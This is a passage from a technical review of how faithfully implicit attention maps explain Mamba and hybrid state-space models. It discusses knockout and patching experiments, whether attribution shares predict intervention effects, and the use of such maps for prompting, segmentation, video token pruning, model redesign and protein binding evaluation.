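A different experiment points to almost the same layers. Sharma and colleagues took 400 prompts, swapped in a different subject, and restored the original hidden state at one position and layer. Up to layer 46, restoring the state at the subject's last token was mainly what brought back the original answer, and after that it was mainly restoring the state at the prompt's last token. In layers 47 to 50, restoring the prompt's last token had much less effect when they held the scan outputs at their values from the swapped prompt. The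 scan seems to help deliver the fact to the end of the prompt about three quarters of the way through the model.

### How facts reach the last token

Endy and colleagues returned to cutting connections between specific pairs of positions. They used 672 prompts, such as "Beats Music is owned by", from CounterFact, a dataset of simple facts. Every model in their main comparison completed them all correctly. They cut the connections from one group of tokens to the last token in all channels of nine consecutive layers, and moved this window through the model.

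For Mamba, they set entries of the scan-only matrix to zero. The layer takes the input weight from the earlier token and the readout weight from the later one. Their printed formula reverses these, but the text makes clear which connection they mean. For Mamba-2, they rewrote the layer to build the whole matrix. They plot the relative change in the probability of the correct token but don't state the size of the drops in the text.

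| Connection cut | Mamba and Falcon-Mamba | Mamba-2 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject to last token | Drop in the later middle layers | Drop in the later middle layers | Drop in the later middle layers |
| Relation words ("is owned by") to last token | Drop, then sharp rise, in later layers | Drop, then sharp rise, in later layers | Large drop in early layers |
| Last token to itself | Drop, then sharp rise, in later layers | Little effect | Little effect |
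| First token to last token | Little effect | Little effect | Clear drop |

The effect of the subject is the most consistent result. It appeared in Mamba models with 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters, Falcon-Mamba-7B, three sizes each of Mamba-2 and GPT-2, and several Llama 3 and Mistral models. In the Mamba models it was strongest roughly 70% of the way through the layers, which agrees with the location Sharma and colleagues found by a different method. The patterns were similar when Endy and colleagues tested each model on all the prompts it answered correctly, rather than only the prompts every model answered correctly.

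The size of the window of layers in which connections are blocked affects the results. Blocking them in a single layer often has little effect, because several neighbouring layers can carry the same information. A nine-layer window covers 14% of a 64-layer model but 37.5% of a 24-layer one, and blocking reduced the smallest models' performance much more. With smaller windows, their results looked more like those of the larger models.

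Endy and colleagues defend the simple cut because it reproduces patterns known from Transformers, but that doesn't show that the cut is complete. They list the convolution as acting on each token independently, but it mixes neighbouring tokens. If each word of "Music is owned by" is one token, the convolution at "by" reaches back to "Music". A copy of the subject's last word then enters the last token's own scan input in every layer, and cutting the subject's entries doesn't remove it.

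The drop is still good evidence that the model uses the severed connections, because the remaining copies didn't make up for them. It is a less reliable measure of how much of the subject's influence travels through those connections. Relation words can also pass on information about the subject that they picked up in earlier layers, so part of the effect of cutting their connections may come from the subject.

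### Cuts that raise the probability of the answer

When Endy and colleagues cut the last token's connection to itself in the final nine layers of Mamba, the probability of the correct answer rose to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. They traced the effect to the last layer by blocking the connection in smaller windows of layers. They call the result surprising and leave the explanation to future work.

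One possible explanation is that the cut makes the model more confident in whichever answer it already ranks highest. Suppose a model gives three options probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Multiplying its logits by five raises the first to 99% without adding any information about the question. The model already answers all 672 prompts correctly, so anything that sharpens its predictions would raise the probability of the correct answer. Repeating the cut on prompts that the model gets wrong would test this, because sharpening would then raise the probability of a wrong answer.

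*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* found a similar effect in a hybrid image classifier. When the coefficients of all the Mamba layers were fixed, the model became more confident while making more errors. The paper therefore also tracks the rank of the correct class, which doesn't change when all the logits grow by the same factor, whereas Endy and colleagues report only probabilities.

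The same paper examines a more general problem with removing parts of a network. The damage may come from losing the information in a layer's output or from disturbing the network at a sensitive point. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced a layer's output with its average over a set of images. They then compared the damage with that from a random change of the same size, which they made by shuffling the channels of the original change.

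In the smallest MambaVision model, removing one layer's output lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average. The random changes lowered it by almost the same amount, with an average difference close to zero (90% interval −0.044 to 0.016 points). In DeiT-Small, a Transformer, removal lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the random change did, so the test can detect the loss of information. Removing all the layers of one type did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the single removals added together, and far more than random changes to the same layers. This is consistent with knockout experiments needing wide windows, since other layers can compensate for the loss of one.

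Endy and colleagues didn't include a random change of matching size, but they did include a partial control. Cutting the first token's connections in the same layers had little effect, which shows that not every cut causes the drop. But the entries for the first token and the subject may differ in size, so a random change as large as the subject's contribution might still do similar damage.

The MambaVision experiments also tested the coefficient path causally by fixing the coefficients in every Mamba layer at their average over images, separately for each position. This removed 20% to 32% of the layers' combined contribution. Most of this loss came from the input and readout weights, while the step size acted mostly as a fixed pattern over positions. Fixing the coefficients in any single layer lowered performance by at most 0.23 points. Selection therefore matters in this model, but most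 of what its Mamba layers contribute doesn't depend on adapting the coefficients to the image.

Kale and colleagues avoid removal because it can put a model in a state it would never reach on a real input. In their hybrid models, they instead replaced a recurrent layer's output with the output from a matching prompt, for example one that leads to Bob instead of Alice. Doing this for the layers that contributed most to the key made the model look up Bob's location and weakened its lookup of Alice's.

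As a control, they made the same replacement in layers that contributed almost nothing. In Nemotron-H, this produced nearly as much of Bob's lookup as before but left Alice's almost intact. So a layer can pass on an inserted signal even if the model doesn't normally get that signal from it. A test of a map therefore needs to show both that new information can take the same route and that the original information disappears.

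### Shares that add up but don't predict effects

Kakati and Puhan made the most detailed comparison between attribution scores and interventions in a selective recurrence. Their method for VMamba, MambaLIFT, takes the difference in class score between an image and a reference image and divides it among the pixels and among the parts of each block. They reset one part of one block at a time to its value for the reference image and measured how much the class score fell.

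If the shares predicted the effects, blocking the parts with larger shares would cause larger falls. The table shows the rank correlations between shares and effects for three kinds of reference image. "Memory" is the part of the score that the state carries from one scan step to later ones.

| Part reset | Noise | Average colour | Blurred image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content entering the state | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
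| Content passing through the skip term | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Step size | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Input weight | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Readout weight | −0.16 | −0.22 | −0.04 |
| All three coefficients (selection) | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.01 |
| Memory | −0.11 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| Whole scan layer | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.26 |

Of the shares for content, selection and memory, only those for content had any predictive value. The mismatch between share and effect was even clearer when memory was reset throughout the network. With noise references, memory's share was 30% of the score difference, but resetting it raised the class score by 29% of that difference. With blurred references, memory's share was 56%, but resetting it lowered the score by only 15%.

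Shares that add up exactly to the total change can still have the wrong sign, as a product of two numbers shows. Suppose $a$ is 1 for the reference and 2 for the image, and $b$ is −3 for the reference and 1 for the image. Their product rises by 5, from −3 to 2. MambaLIFT splits the joint part of the change equally, which gives $a$ a share of −1 and $b$ a share of 6. But resetting only $a$ to its reference value lowers the product from 2 to 1, so the effect of $a$ is +1. The signs differ because the share averages over both values of $b$, while the intervention uses only the value for the image.

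Kakati and Puhan traced the scores through one of VMamba's four scans at a time, and each map had a rank correlation between 0.44 and 0.77 with the complete map. One direction accounted for 3% of the total score and another for 62%. In the first block, for a photograph of two elephants, one row scan counted mostly against the class and the other three scans counted mostly for it. The experiments don't show how much the classifier depends on each direction, because these figures are shares of the score and the resets covered all four directions together.

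MambaLIFT nevertheless did well in deletion tests. With deleted pixels replaced by the average colour, the gap between the two deletion orders was 4.16 for the smaller VMamba model and 3.81 for the larger one, compared with 3.88 and 3.72 for MambaLRP. With blurred replacements, MambaLIFT's lead over MambaLRP nearly disappeared, with a 95% interval of 0.003 to 0.118 for the smaller model and −0.029 to 0.087 for the larger one.

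The same method therefore ranked pixels well but failed to predict the effect of changing part of the mechanism. This matters for implicit attention because its strongest results also come from deletion tests.

Kakati and Puhan's result doesn't directly apply to implicit attention maps, which they didn't test. MambaLIFT assigns part of the score to the coefficients, whereas an implicit attention matrix treats them as fixed. Removing an entry changes the output of that layer by exactly the amount the matrix gives, so the kind of mismatch in the example can arise only in later layers, where activations, gates and coefficients all respond to the change.

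### Entry size and knockout effect

No published study appears to have measured whether larger implicit attention entries have larger knockout effects. The two closest results suggest different answers.

Endy and colleagues ranked channels by how slowly their state decays at a step size of 1. They then cut the connections from the subject to the last token in only the slowest third or only the fastest third of channels. Cutting the slow channels had almost the same effect as cutting all channels, while cutting the fast ones did little or nothing. This fits the matrix view, since the fast channels' entries should already be close to zero. Over ten tokens, a decay factor of 0.95 per token leaves 60% of a token's contribution, while a factor of 0.5 leaves 0.1%.

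The ranking is only a rough guide to the size of the entries because it leaves out the step size that each channel computes for each token. A channel that keeps 20% of its state at a step size of 1 keeps 85% at a step size of 0.1. For connections from the relation words, the first token or the last token itself, cutting slow channels gave similar results to cutting fast ones.

The first token is the opposite case. Nguyen and colleagues sampled 200 channels per layer in Falcon-Mamba-7B and found that the weight on the first token dominates in the later layers. Yet when Endy and colleagues cut that token's connection to the last token in the same model, the prediction changed little. A token with a large weight can contribute almost nothing if its value is close to zero, or it can contribute the same vector for every text, which later layers may ignore. The two groups used different texts,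 and neither measured the size of the values.

A direct test would use prompts with known answers. For each layer and each earlier token, researchers would record the token's entry in the last row of the full-block matrix, averaged over channels, and the length of its contribution vector after the final projection. They would then remove that contribution and measure the change in the logit and rank of the correct answer. Rank correlations within each layer would show whether the averaged entries predict these effects, and whether the vector lengths predict them better.

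Some correlation is inevitable, because removing a contribution of zero changes nothing and removing a large one disturbs the network more. The test therefore needs a random change of the same size at the same place as a control, as in the MambaVision experiments. It also needs a simple baseline that predicts the effect from the distance between tokens alone. Replacing the contribution with one from a matching prompt would show whether the results depend on unnatural states. Researchers could measure the coefficient path by recomputing the coefficients without the token while leaving its content in place.

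The computation is manageable. A 20-token prompt in a 64-layer model has 1,280 connections to the last token, so testing each one separately on 672 prompts takes about 860,000 forward passes on short texts. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification Circuit in Mamba* adapted edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of many connections at once, to Mamba-370M. These estimates could help choose the most promising groups of layers to cut together, but the final measurements would still require cutting the connections.

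## Using the maps to prompt, prune and redesign models

Several groups have used implicit attention to make a model more accurate or faster. If acting on a map helps, the map must carry some information about which tokens matter. This is weaker evidence of faithfulness than a knockout, because a map can be useful without being faithful, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's example of highlights whose only use is to reveal when a model is wrong. It is weaker still if random words, or a single number per token, would have helped as much.

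### Keywords in prompts

A language model often does better on a task after seeing a few solved examples in its prompt. *Post Hoc Explanations of Language Models Can Improve Language Models* (Krishna, Ma et al., 2023) introduces AMPLIFY, a method that adds to each example a sentence naming its most important words. From the examples that the large model got wrong, AMPLIFY picks those on which a small proxy model was most confidently wrong. It then scores each word by its contribution to the proxy's score for the correct answer, which takes little compute because the proxy is small, and presents the top five words as clues to that answer. On Snarks, a test of recognizing sarcasm, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 52.7% to 80.5%.

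Wolf and colleagues used a Mamba model with 790 million parameters as the proxy and chose the words by implicit attention. They then prompted two larger Mamba models:

| Model and task | Plain model | Scan-only keywords | Full-block keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, Snarks | 44.5% | 53.1% | 56.2% |
| 1.3B, CommonsenseQA | 52.2% | 53.6% | 54.7% |
| 1.3B, Formal Fallacies | 40.1% | 44.3% | 45.2% |
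| 2.8B, Snarks | 48.8% | 58.1% | 60.0% |
| 2.8B, CommonsenseQA | 53.1% | 56.1% | 56.1% |
| 2.8B, Formal Fallacies | 44.7% | 47.8% | 47.9% |

The average gain with full-block keywords is 6.1 points, although the paper's text puts it at 9.8%. Scan-only keywords give a gain of 4.9 points. Most of the remaining 1.2 comes from Snarks, where the results are least reliable. Guessing scores 50% on that task, and both plain models started below that. The Snarks scores that Krishna and colleagues report all fit a test of 36 questions, in which one answer is worth 2.8 points. If Wolf and colleagues used the same questions, the lead of full-block over scan-only keywords on the smaller model is about one answer. The percentages in Wolf and colleagues' paper aren't multiples of 1/36, so they may be averages over several runs, but the paper gives no margins of error.

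The experiment also lacks a control with random keywords. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2024), in *Self-AMPLIFY*, ran one on Mistral-7B, a Transformer, with five datasets and two ways of choosing the examples. Keywords from two established attribution methods gave average accuracies of 57.5% and 57.7%, about three points above random keywords (54.6%) and about the same as asking the model to list the important words (57.6%). On Snarks, one of the attribution methods only tied with random words in one of the two settings, and scores typically varied by 5 to 8 points between runs.

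The attributions in this method come from a smaller proxy model, so the map doesn't have to be faithful to the model that receives the prompt. The words only have to be relevant to the task. A map faithful to the proxy could even do harm if the proxy had relied on irrelevant words, because the map would show them.

### Masks from image labels

Labelling every pixel of a photograph by hand is slow, so weakly supervised segmentation starts from labels for whole images, such as "dog". Researchers train a classifier on these labels, turn its explanation maps into rough object masks, and use the masks to train a segmentation model.

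Wolf and colleagues tested the masks themselves on Pascal VOC 2012, a set of photographs with 20 kinds of object. Masks from Mamba-Attribution on a small Vision Mamba reached a mean intersection over union of 52.1%. Class activation maps, which weight a network's final features by their importance for a class, reached 36.0% on the transformer DeiT-Small. ToCo, which trains the network specifically to produce better masks, reached 61.1%.

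The comparison with class activation maps changes both the classifier and the explanation method. Running class activation maps on the same Vision Mamba would have separated their effects, but the paper doesn't report this. The transformer's maps may also have needed a different threshold. They scored 49.1% on the background, compared with 81.8% for Mamba-Attribution, which suggests they spread far beyond the objects.

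The averages hide large differences between classes. Mamba-Attribution scored 77.3% on aeroplanes, compared with 17.5% for class activation maps, but only 20.8% on dogs, compared with 55.3%. As with the object outlines in ImageNet, a good mask has to cover the whole object, whether or not the classifier relied on all of it. The result therefore supports using the maps as an easy source of masks, but it is weak evidence about their faithfulness.

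### Choosing which video tokens to keep

Video is a more demanding test, because discarding a token that the model needs can make it answer wrongly. *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs* studies a 12-billion-parameter model with 28 Mamba-2 layers and six attention layers. Each frame is 144 tokens, so 256 frames are almost 37,000 tokens, and the question that follows adds perhaps 100. The aim is to keep only the video tokens that matter for the question.

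The obvious score for a video token is the size of its implicit attention weight in the output at a question token, which in Mamba-2 is the match between the two tokens times the decay between them. The paper finds that a simpler score works better. It leaves out the decay and averages the match for video token $i$ over the $M$ question tokens and $G$ groups of heads:

$$s_i=\frac1{MG}\sum_{m,g}\big|C_m^{(g)}\cdot\bar B_i^{(g)}\big| .$$

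Attention layers use their ordinary softmax weights instead. The model keeps the highest-scoring tokens in their original order, about 25% of the tokens when averaged over the layers. When every layer selects tokens, the model starts with all of them and ends with 12.5%.

The table gives average accuracy on three video question-answering benchmarks without any fine-tuning. The model scores 62.0% when it keeps everything.

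| Layers that select tokens | Exact weight | Match without decay |
|---|---|---|
| 6 attention, 7 Mamba | 54.3% | 61.9% |
| 6 attention, 14 Mamba | 53.9% | 61.5% |
| All | 60.6% | 62.0% |

The exact weight fails as a pruning score because it favours recent frames. With a constant decay of 0.999 per token, a frame 100 frames before the question keeps less than a millionth of its weight, however relevant it is. The tiny weight is correct for that layer, since almost nothing from the frame reaches the question through it. But discarding a token also removes it from all later layers, including attention layers that could have accessed it directly. The score that describes the layer less faithfully is therefore better for choosing which tokens to keep.

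The exact weight does less damage when all layers select tokens, which the paper attributes to weaker decay in deeper layers. But the schedules also differ. The first two versions cut the tokens to about a third almost immediately, while the all-layer version still has nearly 90% of them at the same depth, so a bad early ranking harms it less.

Implicit attention also adds little to token selection by the six ordinary attention layers. Accuracy is 61.7% when only those layers select tokens and 62.0% when the Mamba layers select too. After fine-tuning with token reduction, the figures are 63.27% and 63.34%. The fine-tuned models beat the unreduced model, but they trained on up to 128 frames per video, compared with at most 96 for the unreduced model, so the extra frames could explain some of the gain.

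FastVID, a method that removes redundant video tokens without looking at the question, reached 61.5% at the same budget, half a point below the all-layer version without fine-tuning. Average pooling, which blends tokens instead of choosing among them, lowered accuracy on one benchmark from 69.7% to 66.2% when used in the Mamba layers of the fine-tuned model. Selection clearly helps in those layers, but the practical gain is mostly speed. On 256 frames, the language model starts its answer after 1.2 seconds instead of 4.65.

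Qwen3-VL, a Transformer, lost 3.8 points at the same budget even after fine-tuning. The paper's explanation is that a hybrid's recurrent layers have already stored content from the tokens it discards. To test this, the researchers compared the retained tokens' hidden states with and without the discarded tokens present. In one setting, the states differed by an angle of 45.2° in the hybrid and 22.2° in the Transformer. This fits the explanation, but removing a token also removes its decay step, and the test doesn't separate that effect from the loss of stored content.

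### The step size as a cruder score

Removing decay steps can be useful in itself, because early content then fades less by the end of the input. *DeciMamba* (2024) does this by discarding tokens inside a pretrained Mamba, so that the model can handle longer inputs than it saw in training. *LongMamba* (2025) discards tokens only in channels whose total decay over the training length marks them as long-range.

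*DeciMamba* ranks tokens by their step size alone, a much simpler signal than a matrix of token pairs. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-free Token Reduction for Vision Mamba*, tested the same signal on image classifiers. They averaged each patch's step size over the channels, added up the scan directions, and merged the lowest-scoring patches into similar ones. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet after a 40% cut in computation:

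| Score for each patch | Vim-S | Vim-B |
|---|---|---|
| No reduction | 80.5% | 81.9% |
| Step size | 75.4% | 80.3% |
| Input weight | 74.5% | 79.2% |
| Readout weight | 73.3% | 78.8% |
| Hidden features | 72.6% | 79.5% |
| Similarity to the classification token | 68.8% | 77.8% |

The step size gave the best results at every level of reduction tested. It also partly accounts for the coefficient path, which a token's own matrix entries omit. But it can't reflect a question that comes after the video, since each step size is fixed before the model processes the question.

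Because Ma and colleagues didn't test the full implicit attention matrix and the video study didn't test the step size alone, it remains unclear whether the matrix would select tokens any better than the step size.

### Subtracting one block from another

Differential attention, introduced for Transformers by Ye and colleagues in 2024, computes two attention maps and subtracts a multiple of the second from the first, so weight that both maps put on irrelevant tokens partly cancels. Suppose the first map gives a relevant token 0.7 and an irrelevant one 0.2, while the second gives them 0.1 and 0.2. Subtracting 0.8 times the second map leaves 0.62 and 0.04, which raises the ratio of the two weights from 3.5 to 15.5.

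Schneider and colleagues tried two versions of this for Mamba, one that subtracts the outputs of two S6 layers and one that subtracts the outputs of two whole Mamba blocks. They chose the second because the full-block matrix represents the entire block as a single mixing operation. If both blocks receive the same input $X$ and have matrices $H_1$ and $H_2$, subtracting $\lambda$ times the second output from the first gives $(H_1-\lambda H_2)X$ before normalization, where $\lambda$ is a learned number, so the model never has to compute either matrix.

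On Text8, a language-modelling benchmark where lower scores are better, ordinary Mamba scored 2.577 after ten passes through the data. Subtracting S6 layers gave 2.512, and subtracting whole blocks gave 2.493, both with normalization. According to the paper's text, the S6 version falls short of ordinary Mamba, but the paper's own results show the opposite. The S6 version achieved about three quarters of the improvement, so moving the subtraction to the block level, the step that implicit attention suggested, accounts for the last quarter. The comparison also lacks a version that adds the two outputs, which would show whether subtraction matters or whether any combination of two normalized paths would help.

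The gains at larger scale were modest on ordinary text and bigger on long documents. A 370-million-parameter model that alternated ordinary and differential blocks lowered perplexity from 11.21 to 11.08 on a general test set and from 28.06 to 26.62 on books. In tests of finding facts hidden in long passages, another version with 12 differential layers did up to 2.1 times as well as Mamba after fine-tuning on the task.

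Schneider and colleagues attribute the gains to less attention on irrelevant context. Their evidence comes from a tuned lens, a small predictor trained to read a model's eventual output from an intermediate layer, rather than from implicit attention. In most layers, the lens gave the hidden answer a higher probability in the differential model. This shows that the answer is easier to read from the hidden states, but it doesn't establish that irrelevant tokens have less weight. Comparing the weights on facts and filler in both models' full-block matrices would test the proposed cause directly.

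The redesign's success doesn't depend on whether individual matrix entries explain a prediction. The redesign needed only the observation that a Mamba block mixes tokens much as an attention layer does, so a researcher could have tried subtracting whole blocks without drawing a map.

### A protein model with maps

*Evaluating protein binding interfaces with PUMBA* (Shirali and Narasimhan, 2025) applied implicit attention to biology. PUMBA evaluates whether a computer-generated arrangement of two proteins resembles the way they actually bind. It represents the two surfaces where they meet as images, with channels for properties such as shape, charge and hydropathy (how strongly a region attracts or repels water). It replaces the vision transformer in an earlier model, PIsToN, with Vision Mamba. On one benchmark, this change raised the share of cases in which the top-ranked arrangement was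 acceptable from 15% to 32%. The implicit attention maps played no part in this improvement.

To explain a score, Shirali and Narasimhan averaged the implicit attention maps over channels and layers and marked the regions that stood out. The printed cutoff, a z-score of at least −1.96, would keep nearly every pixel of a normally distributed map, so it is probably a misprint for 1.96. They show the result for one pair of proteins. Both PUMBA and PIsToN gave hydropathy the most attention, and the residues (protein building blocks) that PUMBA highlighted for it were mostly hydrophobic. Shirali and Narasimhan take this as confirmation that the attention is correct.

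The paper doesn't compare the maps with known interfaces, and the example can't replace such a check. The input contains only the region where the proteins meet, so even a random map would highlight part of the interface. The paper also doesn't report what share of the residues in the whole region is hydrophobic, so "mostly hydrophobic" could describe any selection from it. A proper check would use many protein pairs with known contacts, show the model a larger part of each surface, and compare the maps with a ranking of residues by hydropathy, which requires no neural network.
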